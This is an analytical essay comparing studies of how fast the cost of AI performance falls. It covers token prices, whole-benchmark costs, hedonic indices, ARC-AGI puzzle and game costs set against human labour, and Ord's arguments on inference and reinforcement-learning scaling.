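The method also leaves out how many tokens a model uses. Epoch AI examined this, and a passage quoted by the blog Simian Words reports that the cost of running the tests had fallen about as fast as token prices. That is plausible for the period, because the models behind these prices answered without long reasoning. Assuming the same for the reasoning models that followed o1 would be much riskier.

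### The price of a whole test

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) estimated how the cost of running a whole benchmark changed over time for models with the same score. It calculated each cost by multiplying the number of tokens the model used, taken from Epoch AI's records, by the lowest token price on offer, taken from archived web pages dated April 2024 to November 2025. The estimate used only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost.

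The cost fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond (90% interval 2.4 to 11.5) and 11.7-fold a year on a set of mock competition mathematics problems (5.3 to 25.9). On the software bugs in SWE-bench Verified, it fell 4.7-fold a year, but with only 13 data points the 90% interval runs from a rise of almost half to a 32-fold fall. Gundlach and colleagues summarise these results as a fall of 5 to 10 times a year.

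Their rates are lower than most of Epoch AI's partly because they counted tokens. They also started later, after the first years of commercial models, and had far more models per benchmark. When they included every model instead of only the best value ones, prices fell less, by 1.6-fold to 7-fold, so buyers who did not shop around gained less.

The averages combine very different rates of decline for high and low scores. On GPQA Diamond, the cost fell 31-fold a year among models in the top score band but only 1.7-fold a year in the lowest.

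Although prices fell, the average cost of running SWE-bench Verified stayed roughly flat, the cost of running GPQA Diamond rose, and some models cost thousands of dollars to test. The cost of a run with the top-scoring model at any given time rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues explain that prices can fall while the cost of a run rises because higher scores can take much more inference. For example, if inference becomes ten times cheaper but gaining one more point takes a hundred times as much of it, the new record costs ten times as much as the old one.

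They also asked how much of the improvement in scores came with higher spending. Holding cost fixed cut the rate of progress on GPQA Diamond about in half, but made much less difference on the mathematics and software tests. This gives some support to Ord's claim that inference scaling accounts for most recent gains, but only on one of the three benchmarks.

### New scores get cheaper fastest

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) summarise a later Epoch AI study, *The plunging price of thought* (2026). Epoch AI's researchers looked for the cheapest way to reach given scores on five benchmarks of science, mathematics and games such as chess, over about three years. They counted the cost of answering the questions and considered different reasoning settings for each model as well as different models.

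The cost of a given score fell 47% per quarter on average, or 13-fold a year. Mathematics was faster, at 16-fold to 19-fold, and games were slower, at 7-fold to 10-fold. In one example, a score of 75% on GPQA Diamond cost 30 cents per question in January 2025 and four hundredths of a cent just under 18 months later, a 725-fold fall. (Roodman and Bye call the earlier model o3, but the date fits o3-mini, a smaller model.)

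The cost of reaching a given score falls fastest just after a model first reaches it, by 66% per quarter, or 75-fold a year. Two years later, it falls by 32% per quarter, or 4.7-fold a year. Roodman and Bye suggest that a company can charge a premium while it is the only one offering a new level of performance, and loses that premium when competitors catch up. Waste may also contribute, because the first system to reach a score seldom does so in the cheapest way, and o3-preview is an extreme case.

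An average rate of decline can also hide periods when prices barely changed. TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026) reports that costs on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, changed little between 2025 and 2026 and then dropped sharply in mid-2026. Someone looking only at FrontierMath in early 2026 would have concluded that prices had stopped falling, as ARC-AGI-1 seemed to show in the summer of 2025. The claim that the trend goes back five years is weaker than the rest because the figures from before 2023 are estimates.

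In a comment on Roodman and Bye's summary, Nils H. Lehr asked how much of the fall in prices was subsidized by investors, since AI companies sell some of their services at a loss. Subsidies could matter for a single price, but they are too small to explain the trend. If a company went from keeping half its price as profit to charging half of what the service cost to provide, the result would be a one-time fourfold drop, whereas prices falling 13-fold a year drop about 2,200-fold in three years.

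The other reader, who writes as Mira, argued that the price of answering a benchmark question is only part of the cost of real work. A business also pays for failed attempts, software that checks the output and a person to approve it. Mira expected the cost of finished work to fall much more slowly than benchmark prices, and the benchmark data doesn't contradict that.

### An index for the whole market

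Economists have a standard way of measuring prices when products keep improving. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) applied it to AI and found that prices fell much more slowly, by about 40% a year.

Zhu calculated a price index that follows the same products from month to month, as statistical agencies often do, and found that prices fell only 7% a year from January 2025 to July 2026. But AI companies rarely cut the price of an existing model. Instead, they release a better one at a similar price, and this kind of index doesn't count that improvement.

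Zhu therefore also built a hedonic index, which estimates how much buyers pay for quality and then removes that part from the price. The data are 21,024 list prices for 3,208 models. To measure quality, Zhu combined 4,605 scores from 64 benchmarks into one capability number per model, θ. The index comes from fitting

log(price per token) = α + βθ + δ

where β is how much the price rises with capability and δ is a separate value for each month. The change in δ from one month to the next is the price change for a model of the same capability. It equals the change in the average log price minus β times the change in average capability.

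The main result can be roughly reproduced from three numbers. The average log price of the models on sale rose by 0.07 a year. Their average capability rose by 1.46 standard deviations over 18 months. Each extra standard deviation added about 0.56 to the log price, or about 1.75 times the price. Multiplying the capability gain by 0.56 gives 0.82 over 18 months, or 0.55 a year, close to the 0.58 from Zhu's month-by-month calculation. Subtracting 0.07 from Zhu's 0.58 shows that log prices adjusted for capability fell by 0.51 a year, or about 1.7-fold. The whole fall comes from better models, since the average price rose.

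The result is uncertain. The 95% interval runs from 0.11 to 0.89, and other reasonable ways of handling errors in the capability scores give central estimates of up to 0.89, or a 2.4-fold fall per year. Half of the total change happened in two months, February and September 2025, when cheap and capable models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data. The index did not fall from January to July 2026, while the price of scoring 88% on ARC-AGI-1 fell nearly 600-fold over about the same months.

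(An earlier version of Zhu's paper gave a faster rate of 0.73. It included August 2026, for which the prices came from a different source, and the change of source produced most of that month's fall.)

Zhu also checked whether the ten benchmarks that link older models to newer ones worked differently for models released in different years. Nine could be tested, and six showed signs of this. That could mean developers had trained later models on the questions, although models from different years differ in other ways too. Removing the six hardly changed the ranking of the models (the old and new rankings had a correlation of 0.998), but it cut the annual fall from 0.89 to 0.38 under one treatment of the errors and from 0.75 to 0.35 under another. Under Zhu's main method, the fall went from 0.51 to 0.34, a change small enough to be chance.

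The index can change even when the ranking doesn't, because it depends on how far apart the models are, not just their order. Without the suspect benchmarks, a standard deviation of capability was worth about half as much in the market, so the same improvement counted for less in the index. The studies of fixed scores have a related weakness. If a cheap model reaches a score because it was trained on the questions, these studies record a price fall that a buyer with new questions would not get.

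Zhu also tried to measure the cost per completed task but could not tell whether it had risen or fallen. The token counts came from one set of measurements in the summer of 2026, which Zhu had to apply to every earlier month. They covered only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest costs in Epoch AI's report. The current version omits an earlier claim about this cost. CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, a company blog post from August 2026, does estimate a rapid fall, with a given level of capability costing about a thirtieth as much per task as a year before.

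### How the rates can all be right

Suppose model A solves a task in January using 100,000 tokens at $10 per million, so the task costs $1. In December, an equally capable new model, B, costs $5 per million tokens and needs only 20,000 tokens for the same task. Model A stays on sale at its old price.

An index that follows existing models shows no change, because A still costs $10. The lowest token price for A's level of capability has fallen by 50%. The average token price, weighting both models equally as Zhu does, has fallen by 29%. The cost of the task has fallen by 90%, from $1 to 10 cents. All four figures are correct, but a customer with a task to finish cares about the last one.

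The cost of running ARC-AGI-1 fell 390-fold between o3-preview and GPT-5.2 Pro because the newer model used far fewer tokens. A measure based on token prices alone would have shown a rise.

The average rate also depends on whether every model counts equally. For 56 models with 2025 usage data from one marketplace, a simpler version of Zhu's hedonic index fell about 7-fold a year with equal weights and about 22-fold when popular models counted for more. The sample is small and the intervals are wide, but the rates are close to those found by Gundlach and colleagues and by Roodman and Bye. Much of the gap between Zhu's main result and theirs may come from thousands of listings that few people use.

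Older capabilities get cheaper more slowly. Zhu found that the lowest token price for any model above the median capability of January 2025 fell only 1.6-fold a year, close to the 1.7-fold that Gundlach and colleagues found in their lowest band.

The table applies each rate to two price drops. The first is from $4,560, the current estimate for o3-preview's high-compute run, to the $5 a person might charge. The second is from $27 for the low-compute run to the 49 cents at which Gemini 3 Pro reached about the same score.

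| Source of the rate | What it prices | Fall per year | Years from $4,560 to $5 (912-fold) | Years from $27 to $0.49 (54-fold) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord's assumption, January 2025 | Computation for the same result | 4-fold | 4.9 | 2.9 |
| Epoch AI, March 2025 | Tokens, cheapest model at a fixed score | 9-fold to 900-fold | 3.1 to 1.0 | 1.8 to 0.6 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | A whole test at a fixed score | 5-fold to 10-fold | 4.2 to 3.0 | 2.5 to 1.7 |
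| Gundlach and colleagues, top band | The same, for the highest scores | 31-fold | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Roodman and Bye, average | Cheapest way to a fixed score | 13-fold | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| Roodman and Bye, new scores | The same, just after a model first reaches the score | 75-fold | 1.6 | 0.9 |
| Zhu | Tokens across the market, adjusted for capability | 1.7-fold | 13.4 | 7.8 |
| **Observed on ARC-AGI-1** | Cost per puzzle | | **1.0 to 1.6** | **0.9** |

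The price of the higher score fell faster than almost every rate in the table. Roodman and Bye found that the 75-fold rate, which seems to match, does not last. If that rate declined evenly to 4.7-fold over two years and then stayed there, the 912-fold fall would take about 2.6 years, at least a year longer than it took on ARC-AGI-1.

For the lower score, where the starting cost includes less waste, the same slowing path gives 1.1 years, close to the observed 11 months. By that measure, ARC-AGI-1 behaved much like other benchmarks on which models had just reached a new score. Its later price fall was less typical. By July 2026 a buyer could get 89% for 2 cents, about 1,350 times less than the $27 that o3-preview's lower score had cost 19 months earlier. That is nearly twice the fall in Roodman and Bye's GPQA Diamond example, over about the same time and for a higher score. Practice on ARC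 puzzles may explain the difference, or the $27 estimate may be too high.

Ord's fourfold annual rate looks more accurate across these benchmarks than it did on ARC-AGI-1 alone. Gundlach and colleagues later found a similar rate for models that anyone can download, with better algorithms and chips together cutting costs 4.6-fold to 4.7-fold a year. Roodman and Bye also found a 4.7-fold rate for scores that were two years old. Ord's rate was a reasonable guess for an established capability, but Ord applied it to one that a single unreleased model had just reached.

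### Which causes could run out

The investment firm a16z pointed out in 2024 that computers had become cheaper mainly because transistors shrank, so people could expect the trend to continue as long as transistors kept shrinking. AI answers have become cheaper for several reasons, which makes their future price harder to predict.

Gundlach and colleagues tried to separate three of these causes: better algorithms, cheaper chips and shrinking profit margins. They assumed that companies hosting downloadable models can't charge much more than the computation costs, because any competitor can host the same model. A fall in those prices should therefore reflect better algorithms and cheaper chips. On GPQA Diamond, those prices fell 4.6-fold a year. The chip cost of the same work falls 30% a year, which accounts for a factor of 1.4 and leaves 3.2 for algorithms. The price for all models together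 fell 5.3-fold, and the remaining factor of about 1.15 would be shrinking profit margins. On the mathematics problems, the same calculation gives 3.3 for algorithms, 1.4 for chips and 2.5 for margins.

The difference between downloadable and other models could be due to chance, given the large uncertainty. The result also depends on keeping only the best value models. Across all downloadable models, the cost on GPQA Diamond fell just 1.2-fold a year, a smaller drop than cheaper chips alone should have produced. A LessWrong post, *How fast is algorithmic progress in AI inference*, estimates the gain from algorithms at 3-fold to 10-fold a year after trying to remove the effects of competition and chips.

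Of the causes of falling prices, shrinking profit margins will run out first. A company can give up its margin only once, and after that its price can fall only as fast as its costs. Gundlach and colleagues think margin cuts explain a sudden price drop for scores of 40% to 60% on GPQA Diamond, which occurred for proprietary models but not for downloadable ones. Margins can also grow again if chips are scarce.

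Shortening a model's reasoning can only save so much, because the model still has to write the answer. Gemini 3 Pro used 96 tokens of reasoning on one ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, which leaves little to cut, and a saving like the one from o3-preview to GPT-5.2 Pro can't happen again on the same puzzles. Tasks with many steps have a higher minimum number of tokens. A model doing an engineer's week of work has to go through many of the same steps as the engineer, such as reading files, running tests and correcting mistakes.

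The savings from better serving software, which probably accounts for part of OpenAI's 80% price cut for o3, are limited as well. Much of the gain comes from keeping chips busy, and that gain ends once the chips are fully used. Engineers can still reduce the arithmetic for each token, for instance by storing the model's parameters at lower precision, but at some point the model becomes less accurate.

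Developers have had success shrinking models through distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a large one, but nobody knows how small a model can be and still have a given ability. Another approach is a mixture of experts, a large model that uses only some of its parameters for each token. Gundlach and colleagues found that such models provided much of the best value among downloadable models at higher scores, while ordinary models were still cheaper at the lowest scores. They suspect that each expert must reach a minimum size to be useful, which would limit how finely a developer can divide a model.

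Distillation also requires a larger model for the smaller one to learn from. If developers stopped building expensive models because nobody would pay for them, the cheap ones would have less to imitate. So the price declines caused by distillation depend partly on the inference scaling that distillation later makes cheaper.

Cheaper chips are the steadiest cause of falling prices but one of the weakest. If prices fell only because of cheaper chips, at 30% a year, going from $4,560 to $5 would take 19 years. Nearly all the speed of the declines in the table therefore comes from the causes grouped under algorithms, which include better training data, distillation, mixtures of experts and more efficient software. No study has measured these separately, so there is no good way to tell which is close to its limit.

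## What new capabilities cost at first, and when they are worth it

The price of a capability can only fall once some model has it, and somebody has to pay for that first model. If every new capability initially cost a thousand times what a person charges, developers might run out of customers before it became cheap. ARC Prize has released two harder tests since ARC-AGI-1, which can be used to check whether o3-preview's cost was typical.

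### The second set of puzzles

ARC-AGI-2 uses the same coloured grids as ARC-AGI-1, but its rules take more steps to work out. People need about five minutes per puzzle, ten times as long as before, according to ARC Prize's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

At first, spending more did not raise scores. In June 2025, ARC Prize listed o3 at 6.5% for $0.83 per puzzle and o3-pro at 4.9% for $7.55. Six months later, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 54.2% for $15.72. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes the system that held the record in February 2026, with 72.9% for $38.99 per puzzle. The system collected many candidate answers and judged each by the reasoning behind it. OpenAI's service was unstable during the test, and Land says repeated requests raised the cost.

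A panel of people who solved every ARC-AGI-2 puzzle cost about $17 per puzzle. Land's system cost $53 for each puzzle it solved and GPT-5.2 Pro cost $29, so both were only about two or three times as expensive as people.

These prices also fell. At the end of July 2026, ARC Prize measured DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 at 61.4% for 4 cents per puzzle. GPT-5.2 Pro had scored lower at about 390 times the cost. In September, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the successor to V4 Flash, scored 72.9%, the same as Land's system. ARC Prize does not list its cost, but even at ten times its predecessor's cost, it would have been about a hundred times cheaper than Land's system.

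Training on similar puzzles may explain part of this fall, as it may on ARC-AGI-1. ARC Prize's paper describes how a developer could have a model invent puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the successful reasoning, millions of times. This moves expense from each answer to training, where many customers can share it.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with simple games on a 64-by-64 grid. The player gets no instructions and is not told the goal. It has to learn what its actions do by trying them, then finish a series of increasingly hard levels. ARC Prize uses 55 semi-private games to test commercial models.

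ARC Prize scores each level by dividing a typical successful person's number of moves by the model's and squaring the result, so a model that needs twice as many moves as that person gets a quarter of the credit. Later levels count for more. A score of 60% therefore doesn't mean the model finished 60% of the games.

When ARC-AGI-3 came out, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% and 0.18% for two newer models. Testing a model that reasons at length on every game would have cost tens of thousands of dollars, so ARC Prize stopped a model once it had used five times as many moves on a level as a typical human. These models would not have scored well at any level of spending.

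By September, one could. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for two harnesses. A harness is the software that connects a model to the game and manages what the model remembers between moves. The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. The other, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. The costs below are ARC Prize's totals divided by 55.

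| Reasoning effort | Standard harness: score | Cost per game | Provider's harness: score | Cost per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $905 | 96.7% | $426 |
| Low | 17.5% | $694 | 98.0% | $387 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $874 | 98.4% | $351 |
| High | 54.8% | $740 | 99.9% | $342 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $678 | 98.4% | $330 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $475 | 98.6% | $315 |

The best score in the standard harness cost $26,098 in total, and the best in the provider's harness cost $18,817.

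ARC Prize paid people $115 for a 90-minute session in which they tried about nine games, or $12.78 per game tried, plus $5 for each game completed. Astra's 99.9% run cost 27 times as much per game tried. But many of the human attempts failed. ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of the ten people who tried it finished every level, and in many games six or more did. If a buyer paid all ten, each completed game would cost about $69 when two succeeded and $26 when six did. Per completed game, Astra cost between 5 and 13 times as much as people.

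(ARC Prize also works out what the brain's energy would cost as electricity, which is less than a tenth of a cent per game, and calls this a closer comparison with AI. It isn't much use to a buyer, who has to pay the whole person. Astra's price also covers chips, buildings and profit as well as electricity.)

### When more reasoning costs less

In the standard harness, Astra at maximum effort cost about half as much as Astra with no reasoning and scored 27.5 points higher. In the provider's harness, the cost fell with each increase in effort. With o3-preview, by contrast, a higher score cost much more.

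The likely reason is that a game's cost is the cost per move times the number of moves. Suppose a game has six levels, and a person needs 20 moves for each. A model that thinks carefully and needs half as many moves finishes in 60. A model that matches the person on the first three levels, then gets stuck on the fourth until ARC Prize stops it after 100 moves there, uses 160 in total. The careful model could spend two and a half times as much per move and still cost less. At maximum effort in the provider's harness, Astra did use about half as many moves per level as people.

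The spring models wasted many moves in this way. In one public game, Claude Opus 4.7 worked out the first level almost at once, but it did not discover the second level's new element until move 227, and it then inferred rules that did not exist. GPT-5.5 mistook another game for Breakout.

o3-preview made 1,024 separate attempts at each puzzle, so a bad attempt did not make the others longer. In a game, a bad move may have to be undone, and the model then has to process the screen and work out its next move again. Extra reasoning can therefore save at least as much as it costs on tasks with many dependent steps. The same should be true of an engineer's work, where an hour of planning can save a day of repairs, although we can't tell from the games alone how often that happens.

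Astra was an exception to this pattern in the standard harness, where it scored twice as high with reasoning turned off as with low effort. Perhaps with reasoning off it worked through the problems in its visible notes, which this harness keeps, while at low effort it did so in its hidden reasoning, which the harness discards.

Better memory also saved money. On the games that Astra solved in both harnesses at the same effort, it used 49% fewer tokens in the provider's harness. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported a similar gain for GPT-5.6 Sol. In one game where no leading model had got past the first level in the official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels once it could keep its reasoning. Some of the high early cost of a new ability may come from software that makes a model repeat the same reasoning.

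### Cheaper players so far

Three months after Astra's result, it is hard to say how far the price has fallen. GPT-6.2 has scored 100%, and models from Google and Anthropic have passed 97%, but ARC Prize's list gives no costs for them. The cheapest general models are still far behind. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 78.1% on ARC-AGI-2 in its October version but only 5.81% on the games. On ARC-AGI-1, it similarly took about a year for any model on sale to match o3-preview's higher score.

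Specialised systems are already cheap. Frieder's competition entry scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard in nine hours on a single graphics chip. Even at $3 an hour, the top of Epoch AI's estimate for renting an H100, the whole test would cost $27. Astra cost about a thousand times as much and scored 62.7% in the standard harness. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won the competition with 72.56%.

The thousandfold difference in price is not a like-for-like comparison, however, because the competition uses different games from the ones Astra played and the $27 leaves out the cost of preparing the model. Frieder did not train the model on the test games, but did build the system for this kind of game. It tries a few moves at a time and records in files which rules it has confirmed or rejected. ARC Prize keeps such systems off its official leaderboard because part of the intelligence they display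 comes from their designers. In ARC Prize's own tests, a harness that researchers had designed around a few of the games raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another.

A buyer who needs to repeat one kind of task might be very happy with a specialised system, but it is weak evidence of what the next unfamiliar task will cost.

### Ord on lasting costs

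Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* gives a reason to expect high costs to recur. It compares two charts that OpenAI published with o1. In one, using a hundred times more inference compute raised the model's score on a mathematics competition from about 20% to 80%. In the other, using a hundred times more compute for reinforcement learning raised the score only from about 33% to 66%. Because the slope in the second chart is about half as steep, going from 20% to 80% through reinforcement learning alone would take roughly 10,000 times more training compute.

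At first, scaling up reinforcement learning was cheap because developers did so little of it. If it costs 1% as much as the original training, doing ten times as much raises the total cost by only about 9%. Once the two cost the same, doing ten times as much reinforcement learning multiplies the total by 5.5. In November 2025, Ord thought that xAI had reached this point with Grok 4 and that its rivals were close. Beyond that point, he expected most further gains to come from longer outputs, which customers pay for each time they use the model.

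Ord's own figures also count against part of this argument. By his reading, o3 needed about a third as many tokens as o1 for the same score, and GPT-5 needed about a third as many as o3. More training therefore cut the cost of reaching the same score, perhaps ninefold over the two steps. The cost remains high for tasks that the newest model can do only with a long output.

The game results also fit the claim poorly. Astra scored 35.2% in the standard harness with its reasoning turned off, while the spring models scored under 1%, even though the best of them ran at maximum effort. Longer reasoning before each move can't explain that improvement. Astra may still have used a lot of tokens over a whole game, but so did the models that failed.

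Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* examines longer tasks. METR defines a model's time horizon as how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Ord took a METR chart of this horizon against spending per task and divided the spending by the hours. At its most economical, o3 cost about $40 per hour of human work and Grok 4 about 40 cents, compared with $120 for a software engineer. The hourly cost rose steeply near each model's limit. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour for 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour for two-hour tasks, so a task less than three times as long cost about 25 times as much. For o3's longest tasks, the rate was $350 an hour. Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs, which made Ord suspect that METR's trend partly reflects unsustainable spending. He compared such results to Formula 1 because they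 show what is possible rather than what is practical.

Ord noted that METR had based its price estimates for OpenAI's newer models on o1's price, and that the true costs might be several times lower. OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens for o1 and, from June 2025, $8 for o3. If METR used the full o1 price, correcting it would lower o3's cost from $350 an hour to about $47, well below the engineer's pay.

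Dividing a budget by a time horizon also overstates the hourly cost. The budget on METR's chart is the most that a model may spend on any one task. A model with a two-hour horizon also solves some four-hour and eight-hour tasks, which help to lengthen its horizon, and a budget big enough for those is much more than a two-hour task needs. METR's records of individual runs support this. When recent models completed tasks close to their time horizon, they typically did so for about 3% of what a person would cost, and that share has not risen as the tasks have got longer. Successful runs are likely to be the cheaper ones, so 3% is probably too low as a general figure, but the lack of an upward trend is strong evidence against Ord's conclusion.

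### Two replies

In February 2026, Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI replied that Ord had compared models that were all at the frontier when they were released. That comparison shows what new capabilities cost at first, but not how their prices change afterwards. Denain estimated that the price of a given capability falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 each year.

In Denain's example, the small model o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath in April 2025. In December, GPT-5.2 at low effort reached that score with about 5 million. GPT-5.2's tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell only about threefold in eight months, or about fivefold per year. That rate is at the slow end of Denain's range and is based on one score on one test.

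Denain also doubted the estimate of 10,000, because Ord had read it off a few points on charts with no numbers on the horizontal axis. But Ord had found a version with numbers, which confirmed that each chart covered a hundredfold range. Denain's stronger objection is that the slope depends on the training method. In one comparison, at much smaller scale, a better method more than doubled it. OpenAI also had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient while it was such a small part of the total cost.

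Ryan Greenblatt's reply, *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* (Redwood Research), separates two cases in which a model uses more compute. The model may be doing a bigger job, which would also cost more if a person did it, or it may be using more compute relative to what a person would charge for the same job. Greenblatt would call only the second case inference scaling, because only that brings AI closer to costing more than people.

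Suppose an engineer charges $120 an hour. One model does a one-hour task for $3, and its successor does an eight-hour task for $24. The cost has risen eightfold, but it is still 2.5% of what the engineer would charge for the same task, and progress of this kind could continue indefinitely. If the successor cost $480 instead, that share would rise to 50%. Another twentyfold rise in the share would make the model ten times as expensive as the engineer, so a rise of that size could happen only once.

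Greenblatt suspected that most progress in 2025 was of the cheaper kind, but the graphs in the essay illustrate the idea with invented data. He thought there were exceptions, such as the gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which he said had probably used much more compute relative to human cost. The ARC tests allow a rough comparison of the starting price with human pay.

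| Test and date | System | Score | Cost per puzzle or game | What a person costs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1, December 2024 | o3-preview, 1,024 samples | 87.5% | $4,560 | $5 | 912 |
| ARC-AGI-2, February 2026 | Land's system | 72.9% | $38.99 | $17 | 2.3 |
| ARC-AGI-3, September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, provider's harness | 99.9% | $342 | $12.78 | 27 |

All three systems cost more than a person, so high initial prices do recur. The ratio of system cost to human cost was 912 for o3-preview, then 2.3 and 27 for the two later systems, but three cases with different scores can't establish a trend. Still, both later ratios were far below o3-preview's, which suggests that its cost was unusually high even for a new capability.

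### The break-even rule

Extra compute is worth buying when

Δp × V > ΔC

where Δp is the increase in the chance of success, V is the value of a success and ΔC is the extra cost. For o3-preview, ΔC divided by Δp is the cost of each additional puzzle that the larger run solved, about $38,000 at $80 per million tokens. A buyer should have paid for the larger run only if a solved puzzle was worth more than that.

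The value of a model's solution depends on the buyer's alternatives. If a person will solve the puzzle for $20, no buyer should pay much more than that for a model to solve it, even if a million dollars depends on the answer. Paying $38,000 makes sense only if neither people nor other models can solve the problem for less.

A customer can also wait. If the price of an answer falls 13-fold in the next year, as Roodman and Bye found on average, a $38,000 answer will cost about $3,000. Paying now makes sense only if having the answer a year earlier is worth the extra $35,000. This limits the market for expensive new abilities to customers in a hurry, such as a company racing a competitor to a patent. OpenAI charges 12 times as much per token for GPT-5.2 Pro as for the ordinary model, which suggests that it expects some such customers, although a list price doesn't show how many there are.

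In the games, Astra scored higher and cost less at maximum effort than with no reasoning. The change in cost, ΔC, is therefore negative, so the extra reasoning is justified however little a success is worth.

### What a proof costs

A price of $38,000 might be reasonable in research. In one test, GPT-6 Astra tried 68 hard mathematics problems and solved two. It disproved one conjecture with a counterexample, which took 15 hours and cost $218, and proved another result in 16 hours for $247.

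Those costs cover only the attempts that worked. The buyer could not know in advance which two of the 68 would succeed, so the relevant cost is that of the whole run, about $20,000, or $10,000 per solved problem. Further attempts raised the number of solved problems to five and the total cost to more than $220,000. The three additional solutions therefore cost roughly $67,000 each, more than each additional grid puzzle that o3-preview solved.

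Whether that is expensive depends on the problem. A research group held up by it for years would already have spent more than $67,000 on salaries, but few people would pay even $10,000 to settle a curiosity. The returns were also falling steeply, as they do in the sampling experiments, so a buyer with a fixed budget would probably have done best to try each problem once and wait for the next model. None of these figures includes the cost of checking a proof.

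Extra compute is wasted at any price if the model is so poor at the work that its chance of success stays close to zero. Buntz (2026), in an *R&D World* article on GPT-6 Astra, mentions an experiment in which AI agents had $3,000 and six days to do their own research. They reviewed the literature, wrote code, ran experiments and produced papers, but they kept pursuing weak ideas, and reviewers rejected the papers.

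### Long tasks and reliability

For long tasks, the chance of success may matter more than the price of tokens. Suppose a model is as likely to make a fatal mistake in any hour of work as in any other. If it has an even chance of getting through h hours, its chance of finishing a task of L hours is 2^(−L/h). If each failure means starting again, the expected cost of a success is

c × L × 2^(L/h)

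where c is the model's cost per hour of human work. A person who charges w per hour costs w × L. The model is cheaper as long as

L < h × log₂(w/c)

If a model costs $3.75 per hour of work and an engineer costs $120, the engineer is 32 times as expensive. The base-2 logarithm of 32 is 5, so the model is cheaper for tasks up to five times as long as h, or ten hours if h is two hours. Halving the price of tokens raises that limit only to twelve hours, while doubling h at the original price raises it to twenty.

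Falling prices alone would therefore extend the range of affordable tasks slowly, even at the rates seen since 2024, because a tenfold fall in price adds only 3.3 times h to the length of an affordable task. The calculation is pessimistic because real projects have tests and saved versions, so a model that notices a mistake can go back one step instead of starting again. But it also assumes that the buyer can recognise a failure at no cost, which is optimistic.

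### Enough chips

A buyer who is willing to pay for an answer may still not get it if there are too few chips. Astra cost $342 per game, which would rent one H100 for 171 hours at $2 an hour. If only a third of that money went on chips, it would cover 57 hours, for a game that people spent about ten minutes on. At 57 hours each, a million such tasks a day would keep about 2.4 million H100s busy, roughly twelve times the 200,000 chips that Ord gives for the data centre where xAI trained Grok 4. These figures are rough, and newer chips do more work per hour, but the estimate shows why a company might sell an expensive new ability to thousands of customers long before it could offer it to everyone.

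Cheaper answers relieve a chip shortage only if each answer takes less computation. If a company cuts prices by accepting less profit, demand rises but the chips can't do any more work than before.

Training may face a much harder limit. Ord estimated that reinforcement learning alone would need a million times more computation to produce a gain as large as the step from one main GPT version to the next. That would take five new data centres for every chip in xAI's existing one, and about five years of the world's electricity. No fall in token prices would make that possible, though the estimate depends on the same few charts that Denain questioned.
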